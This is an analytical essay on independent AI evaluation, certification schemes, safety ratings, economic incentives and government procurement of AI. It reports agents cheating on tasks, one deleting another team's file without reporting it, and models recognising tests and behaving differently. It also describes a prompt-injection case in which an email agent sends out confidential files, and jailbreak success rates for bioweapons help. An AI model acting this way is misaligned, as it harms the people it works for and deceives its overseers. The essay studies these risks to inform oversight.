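Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models before release, without seeing how the company uses them internally. In autumn 2026 two leading developers began giving assessors access to their internal operations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

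Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing. An assessor could help by stating whether the redactions change its conclusions. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because developers replace their models often. If a report appears six months late, many buyers may already have moved to a newer model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns.

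Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that a regulator stations inside a bank. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

The agreed scope of an assessment can also limit what an honest assessor finds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI developers, suggests that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths likely to be most informative. This saves money on uninformative tests, but it also lets the developer decide what assessors won't examine.

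The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Making auditors independent would not solve that problem, because their task would still be too narrow.

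### What the Gujarat remedy would require for AI

Under California's SB 813, companies choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs), as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The fee may not depend on the result, but an IVO can still expect to lose a client after a harsh report.

The small number of leading developers makes this worse. An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, while an auditor in Gujarat had hundreds. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and so risk depending financially on the companies they assess. A comment on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compares their position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because it could not afford to lose the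 client.

A central fund, paid for by donors or by a levy on developers, would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on the developers they assess. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer can hardly risk offending it. If the same money came from the fund and a separate body assigned the work, the evaluator would not lose income by displeasing the developer. Evaluators need not be randomly reassigned every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator inside an AI company would.

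Governments could also choose the experts. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, and the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. If a government appoints the experts, developers can't choose their own, although the government may have its own reasons to favour a national champion.

Accreditation would not be enough, since Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike them off. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under a White House agreement on independent assessments. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule favouring accredited auditors, but her question is a good one. California's new register of AI auditors will make it easier to find out who conducted an audit, but not whether the findings were true.

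Back-checks could be fairly cheap for some AI tests. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first evaluator which ones. The developer would have to keep that version available, and the evaluators would need to agree in advance how much variation to expect, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Staff interviews and reviews of internal security would be harder to repeat.

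Without a new law, the owner of a voluntary mark could charge every applicant the same fee, assign each one an evaluator and publish how often back-checks disagreed with the original results. But if a rival mark let developers pick their own evaluator, the developers with the most to hide would choose that mark, as untrustworthy websites chose TRUSTe. A large customer could prevent this by accepting only marks whose owners assign the evaluator.

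## AI certificates and ratings that business buyers use

As of December 2026, a company buying an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) can ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate. It can also look up public ratings of the developer and of the model the agent runs on.

| | What it covers | Who starts it | Main evidence |
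|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A supplier's protection of customer data | The supplier | An accountant's audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation | An audit of policies and procedures |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | The agent's seller | An audit and simulated attacks |
| AI Safety Index | A developer | A non-profit | Experts' grades |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | A model | A security company | Private tests |

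### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

SOC 2 is an audit of a supplier's controls, such as limits on who can read stored data and procedures for responding to a break-in. The professional body for American accountants governs it. A Type I report describes the controls on one date, while a Type II report assesses whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months, according to Fini's *AIUC-1*.

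The audit is voluntary, but many software companies would struggle to sell to large customers without it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) attributes the audit's spread to business buyers who began to require independent proof of security when choosing suppliers. The paper gives no figures for how many did, but the explanation is plausible because the audit saves both sides work. A supplier with 300 business customers can send them all the same report instead of answering 300 questionnaires.

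Audits can be careless even when buyers routinely ask for them. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. If a buyer checks only that a report exists, the supplier has no reason to pay for a thorough audit or even to avoid a sham one.

SOC 2 also leaves out risks specific to AI agents. An agent that reads email might follow an instruction hidden in a message and send confidential files to a stranger, even if the supplier's staff handle data perfectly.

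It is less clear how many buyers require anything specific to AI. Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that business buyers increasingly assess suppliers' AI governance, but gives no numbers and works for Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. Zeltser is more cautious, saying that the clearest reason to get an AIUC-1 certificate would be that buyers ask for one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

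ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. An auditor might check that a company assesses the risks of its AI systems, puts someone in charge of them and reviews the results. The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give a false answer, so two companies with the same certificate could sell chatbots that differ greatly in reliability.

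Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten standards, laws and other instruments for governing AI. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance, credibility and coverage of a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for evidence of real-world impact and for its value as a signal to the market.

EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements give a buyer some reason to trust the certifier, but the buyer learns little about the product from the certificate.

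### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann, and planned to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune (2025)). The July 2026 version of the standard covers six areas:

- Data and privacy: the company must limit an agent's access to data according to its task and user, and keep one customer's data from reaching another.
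- Security: it must stop the agent from acting beyond its permissions, and have outsiders test the agent's resistance to attack.
- Safety: it must prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's purpose, and outside experts must test for both at least every three months.
- Reliability: outside tests look for invented facts and improper use of tools.
- Accountability: the company needs plans for failures, checks on its own suppliers and records of what the agent did.
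- Society: it must guard against misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or other threats to national security.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company could show an auditor that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records each one. A tester would then try to make the agent pay without authority or open restricted data.

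Some protections that a buyer might take for granted are optional for certification, including a system that flags risky outputs for human review and a way for people to intervene while the agent is working. A buyer who needs either one should check the audit report to see whether the agent has it.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's protections, helps close them and then tests the agent. An outside audit firm reviews the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

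AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani has described thousands of simulated attacks, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*. If an agent resisted all of 3,000 attacks chosen at random from the known types, a buyer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. This is useful evidence, but an attacker whose software makes 10,000 attempts might still get through, as might someone with a new kind of attack.

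PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* lists the coding tool Cursor among the certificate's holders. The consortium behind the standard includes JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a member. A bank as large as JP Morgan could create considerable demand for the certificate by requiring it from suppliers, but membership does not commit the bank to do so.

### AIUC's several roles

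AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, advises applicants, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, independent bodies accredit the certifiers. The company selling the agents also chooses its auditor and decides which agents to submit. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. This separates the audit from the advice, but AIUC still tests agents it has helped to prepare.

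Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that borrowers pay for. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost them money. American motor insurers have a similar reason to fund accurate crash tests, but they don't collect certification fees from carmakers. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears. The insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market, where other underwriters may carry much of the risk.

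Insurance could also create demand for the certificate. S&P Global cites a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay on claims involving AI. If ordinary business policies exclude such claims, companies that use agents may need separate cover. A seller might then get certified because insurance depends on it, even if few customers ask for the certificate.

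AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that when many institutions rely on the same few certifiers or test methods, they can all end up with the same false confidence.

### Ratings that developers did not request

Developers choose whether to apply for a certificate, but they can't easily stop others from rating them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Outside experts review public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then grade each developer from A to F in areas such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, no developer earned an overall grade above C+.

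The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, rates individual models. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new models and publishes the results. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker has 17 sets of tests, on subjects ranging from help with chemical weapons to flattery of users.

One set of tests measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

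| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single grade for the company would hide large differences between them. Each percentage is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can also hide differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer whose agents will work in shared storage should look at the result for that scenario rather than the average.

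These percentages also don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular company, whose tasks may offer more or fewer chances. Even harmless cheating may be a warning. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

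Keeping the questions private makes the test harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan sells security services, so it may gain customers when its results worry companies. Even so, published results for many models are more useful to a buyer than each developer's account of its own models.

A company could use the tracker to set a purchasing rule, such as refusing any model that cheats in more than 5% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would meet that limit, but Gemini 4 Neon would not. The tracker is days old, so it is too early to tell whether buyers will adopt such rules.

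### The case for tiered certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that neither the existing certificates nor the ratings reward a company for doing much more than the minimum. Careful and careless developers use the same language, so buyers discount claims from both, as they do in Akerlof's market for used cars. Publishing more information may even hurt a careful developer, because competitors and people suing it can use any weakness it documents in its model, while a company that says little avoids this risk.

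In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers investors rather than customers, but the result fits the idea that people may value safety without being able to recognise it.

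One proposal is for certificates with several tiers, issued by an institution independent of the AI industry. The base tier would rely mainly on evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence that the system benefits the people it affects. The company behind an AI medical assistant, for example, might have to show that patients' health improved as well as that the assistant rarely gave dangerous advice.

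Including benefits in the rating would better help a hospital decide whether to buy the assistant. But if a single grade combines benefit with safety, a very useful product could outrank a safer one. The proposal's minimum level of risk control limits this problem, but a buyer concerned mainly with safety would still need a separate safety score.

The paper's tiers are modeled on LEED, the green building certification, whose partial credit gives owners a reason to aim for the next level. But LEED-certified federal buildings saved little energy, and an AI certificate built the same way might let a company make up for weak security with good documentation. Separate minimum scores for each area, like those in Euro NCAP's car safety ratings, would prevent this.

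SOC 2 is the paper's model for how demand could grow without a law. It supports the claim that large buyers can make a voluntary audit commercially necessary. But SOC 2 has no safety grades, and once most suppliers have a report, having one no longer distinguishes the best. It works more like a private version of the legal minimum than a tier above it. Buyers also had an interest in SOC 2 because the data at risk were often their own, and they have less reason to pay for protection against harm to others.

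The paper acknowledges that buyers may care more about price, speed or brand than about a certificate, so it proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investment decisions and insurance prices. That would help if institutional buyers, investors and insurers wanted to adopt it, but the paper gives no evidence of how many do.

### What competition does to safety spending

Companies may spend on safety even without a certificate, because accidents cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit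 sold, apart from fees and the cost of running the model, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The firm's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The cost would be a with perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents at the model's basic level of safety. With a higher β, additional data reduces accidents faster.

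A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from rivals. The firm gains all those sales, but the industry as a whole gains much less. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For four firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on the model's 0-to-1 similarity scale), with β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.7 times the safety level that would maximise industry profit.

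Adding competitors can still reduce safety spending. In the same example, going from two firms to four lowers each firm's target by about 15%. Each firm sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents.

The provider may also spend too little on safety training because the training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves. If the provider captures half the benefit and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay.

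Certificates for applications do not directly solve this problem, because they reward the firms that build on a model. A certificate for the model itself might help if many of those firms agreed to buy only certified models.

### Whether weak rules backfire

Tsoy disagrees with Laufer and co-authors (2025) about safety rules. In the Laufer model, which has one provider and one firm, a weak rule can leave the product less safe than no rule would. This could happen if the provider did less safety work once the firm had to make up the difference.

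In Tsoy's model, a rule that requires less of firms than they already do has no effect. A stricter rule makes the finished product safer and never leads the provider to invest less. Firms will pay the provider higher fees if it does more of the work, because they then have less to do. Laufer and co-authors reached different results, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler assumptions about the cost of safety and to their not directly modeling competition and bargaining.

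The dispute matters for voluntary certificates because a purchasing requirement for applications works much like a rule imposed on the firms that make them. If Laufer and co-authors are right, a certificate that is easy to get might encourage the provider to leave safety to others, but if Tsoy is right, it would not, though it might also achieve nothing. Settling the question requires evidence of how providers respond in practice, which neither model supplies.

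Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which the audits in Gujarat were far from achieving. Even with perfect enforcement, a very strict rule could make the model unprofitable to use or drive the provider out of the market.

The model covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, such as offensive language or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out accidental harm to consumers. The finding that firms invest more than is best for the industry therefore does not mean that AI products are safer than the public needs.

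### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a motorcycle helmet, an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and change their behaviour. They add that METR no longer considers pre-release capability tests sufficient on their own.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem by recognising emissions tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could find it, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. Gray Swan's private questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the model might still detect that a situation looks artificial.

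Certifiers can make tests more realistic. AIUC tests agents in the setting where customers use them, according to Sigman, which should give the agents fewer clues that they are being tested than a laboratory test would. Certifiers can also compare test results with records of ordinary work. AIUC recommends recording what an agent read, which tools it used, what permissions it had and when a person intervened. It advises against relying on the agent's written explanation of its reasoning, because this may not match how the agent reached its decision. If an agent follows its limits in every test but often breaks them at work, the records should show the difference.

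### Updates and the model underneath

Agents can also change soon after a test. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a seller changes the model in its agent the day after a quarterly test, customers may use the untested version for almost three months. With an annual audit, that version could go unexamined for most of a year.

AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different instructions, additional tools, wider permissions and a larger or different group of customers. It generally prefers to repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect. This keeps the cost down, but someone has to judge correctly which tests those are. A buyer could require the seller to give notice of such changes and repeat the relevant tests before making them.

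The same agent may be safe in one company and dangerous in another. An agent that can only draft refunds for approval needs less protection than one that can send money, even if both use the same model. AIUC therefore argues that a model provider's certificate cannot prove that a particular use is safe. A certificate for the agent that drafts refunds is also weak evidence of how its model behaves in other uses.

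Certifying agents individually can also miss the risk of many agents sharing a model. If 50 banks use separately certified agents built on the same model, a newly discovered flaw in it could affect all of them on the same day. AIUC suggests that financial institutions and authorities track how many institutions depend on a common model or supplier. A single buyer has little reason to collect that information, since it can't see its competitors' contracts.

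### Harm to people outside the sale

Business buyers will pay most readily to prevent their own losses. In a hypothetical example, an agent has a 2% chance each year of costing its owner $1 million, and a 0.01% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs other people $10 billion. The owner's expected loss is $20,000 a year, while everyone else's is $1 million. If a $30,000 certificate halved both risks, it would reduce total expected losses by $510,000 but the owner's by only $10,000, so the owner would not buy it.

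Liability law can narrow this gap by making the owner pay for harm to others. Insurance then turns some of that liability into an annual premium. But policies have limits and few companies could pay $10 billion, so buyers would still not account for much of the worst harm.

AIUC-1 addresses threats to society, and its outside tests cover some harmful outputs. But Zeltser warns that a company can meet some of its safety and society requirements with documents alone. A buyer might not object, since other people would suffer most of the harm if the protections failed.

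In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get past the safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. A company choosing an agent to process invoices has little commercial reason to pay more for the model with the lower rate, even though the difference could matter a great deal to the public.

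## Governments as buyers of AI

Governments have to deal with the consequences when AI harms the public, so they might pay for safety that private buyers would not. US federal purchasing rules allow agencies to pay more for safer AI but seldom require it. In 2026, the Pentagon excluded a developer that insisted on limits on military use of its model.

### What federal purchasing rules ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for most federal agencies. OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has covered new contracts since the end of September 2025. It requires agencies to test AI products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and to keep the right to test them during the contract. An agency's own evaluations must use data that the seller cannot see, so the seller can't tune the product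 to the questions. The memorandum also encourages agencies to make sellers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires every new contract for a large language model to address truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guides for users, and a way to report biased or false answers. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying the memorandum to its own contracts. Neither memorandum binds agencies when they buy for national security systems.

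A footnote in the second memorandum offers the best way to bring a higher safety tier into government purchasing. An agency may use these disclosures to compare bids, as long as it lists the relevant factors when it invites them. The agency could already award points for good safety test results, but it is not required to, and the sellers themselves would supply the evidence.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, turned these policies into a contract clause. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the seller's discretionary policies, and required contractors to use only American AI. After industry objected, a June draft limited the government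 to the purposes in each contract and asked contractors to "maximize" their use of American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had complaints.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. It drops most of the language about ideology and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards.

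| Concern | OMB, April 2025 | OMB, December 2025 | GSA clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | Tests before purchase and during the contract | Summary of known risks and test results | Right to test, and notice of weaker safeguards |
| Security | Official approval before use, and no training on agency data without consent | None of its own | Limits on who may handle government data |
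| Political neutrality | None | Required in every new contract | Accurate answers, and tests for ideological content |
| Supplier nationality | Preference for American AI | Agencies may ask about training abroad | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for open-source parts |
| Freedom of use | Protection against dependence on one seller | Seller discloses its use policy | Clause overrides conflicting seller terms |

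The last entry comes from Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Most of these terms set a minimum that every seller must meet. A seller whose model is much safer than the contract requires gains an advantage only if the agency decides to count the extra safety.

### Outside certification for cloud security

Federal buyers require outside certification for one part of an AI product, its cloud security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, reviews cloud services at three levels, based on how much harm a breach could do. The conventional route requires 156 security controls at the low level, 323 at the moderate and 410 at the high. An accredited assessor, usually hired and paid by the cloud company, checks the controls, and other agencies can reuse the results. In 2025 the programme opened a faster route and gave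 AI services priority.

FedRAMP shows that the government can make a demanding, graded certificate a normal condition of sale. But an agency picks the level based on how sensitive its data is, so a company gains nothing from a higher level than its customers need. Like SOC 2, FedRAMP covers the service around the model but not how the model behaves.

### How much the government spends

Direct federal spending looks small compared with the leading developers' income. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, a figure repeated in AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). That averages at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $5 billion in August 2025. The company has grown a great deal since.

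Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year of their chatbots for $1 through OneGov, a programme through which the GSA negotiates directly with software companies. Discounts are still its main attraction. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that in October 2026 a Maryland firm became the first small business with a direct OneGov contract, offering reduced prices until September 2028.

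A developer is unlikely to retrain its best model just for a federal contract worth 2% of its revenue, but it may value the contract for other reasons, such as reassuring banks and hospitals. The government also influences thousands of contractors, who may avoid a product that their largest customer has banned.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events, drawn from the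 appeals court's opinion:

- January 2026: Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until 27 February to accept such a term.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply-chain risk.
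- 6 March: the department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

On 27 February President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). Hegseth's announcement the same day barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

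The two sides disagreed less about the prohibited uses than about who should decide on them. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances on both uses and the government rejected any restrictions. Yet a Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's terms would have prevented little that the Pentagon planned to do.

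The government's better argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will work, and cannot stop to negotiate with the supplier over whether a lawful order falls within its policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

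However, the Pentagon could have dealt with that concern by ending the contract and buying another model. Anthropic mainly challenged the label and the wider ban. In its October petition, it argued that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

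### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two laws, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March 2026 while the case continued, and set it aside on 27 August. She called the government's record supporting it "slim". She held that the designation violated Anthropic's right to free speech because it was based on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

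The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority, Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas, accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas had worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

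On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon's exclusion stands. The rulings leave roughly the situation MeriTalk described in the spring: military contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other agencies may still buy it.

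### Safer products and stricter terms

The case shows that a large public buyer will not always favour the supplier with the stricter terms. But Anthropic's terms restricted what the customer could do, which most safety marks do not. Better brakes, for example, do not limit where a car's owner can drive. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon would reject a model for resisting hidden instructions better or inventing fewer facts, and a military buyer should want both.

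For AI, though, the two kinds of safety overlap. A policy of refusing questions about pathogens makes a model safer for the public but less useful to a laboratory working on defences against them. GSA's March draft would have stopped civilian agencies' models from refusing on the basis of such policies, but would still have required the seller to report any weakening of the models' safeguards. The appeals court's reasoning causes a similar difficulty, because the ability to update a model, which developers need to fix dangerous behaviour, also lets them influence it after sale.

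Other developers may also become more cautious. Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary tier that limits military or police use would have to consider the risk of losing business from contractors as well as from the government.

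### Buyers with conditions of their own

California has moved in a different direction from the Pentagon. Its 2026 executive order on AI vendors requires companies seeking state contracts to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to Fox-Sowell. State agencies have also gained access to Claude. Once California designates independent verification organizations, their audits could help vendors show they have addressed these risks.

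European public bodies can use voluntary model contract clauses that purchasing experts drafted with the European Commission's support and revised in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also lets the buyer arrange an audit. These duties largely repeat the AI Act's requirements for such systems, so they help a buyer enforce the legal minimum. A lighter version applies similar requirements to systems that the act mostly does not regulate, which sets a standard above the legal minimum.

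British guidance from 2020 advises departments to assess an AI system's likely effects before buying it and to avoid depending on one supplier. It does not recommend requesting an AI safety certificate. In 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund for new ways to test AI and began work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do it. It planned to introduce certification for them later.

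Singapore launched a testing kit, AI Verify, in 2022. A company runs technical tests on its own system, answers questions about its procedures and receives a report. The report has no pass mark, so the kit helps a careful buyer compare products but can't serve as a simple purchasing requirement. In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that matched specialist testing firms with organisations using generative AI. Outside testers like these could give a public buyer more independent evidence than the seller's own report.

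None of these schemes yet has evidence comparable to the evidence for green buildings in California. Many governments would also struggle to test AI themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Buyers without their own experts have the most to gain from outside certificates, but they are also the least able to tell when a certificate is bad.

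### A threshold or extra points

A government buying AI can exclude every product below a safety threshold, or it can give safer products extra points when comparing bids. If it uses points, it also has to decide how much more it will pay for safety. Suppose a tender awards 60 points for quality, 30 for price and 10 for a safety certificate. The cheapest bid gets all 30 price points, and any other bid gets 30 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

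If two products are equally good and the uncertified one costs $1 million, the certified one would win at $1.2 million, where it would score 25 points for price and 10 for safety. It would lose only above $1.5 million. If safety earned it 5 points instead of 10, that limit would fall to $1.2 million. Small changes in the weights can therefore decide whether makers recover the cost of a certificate.

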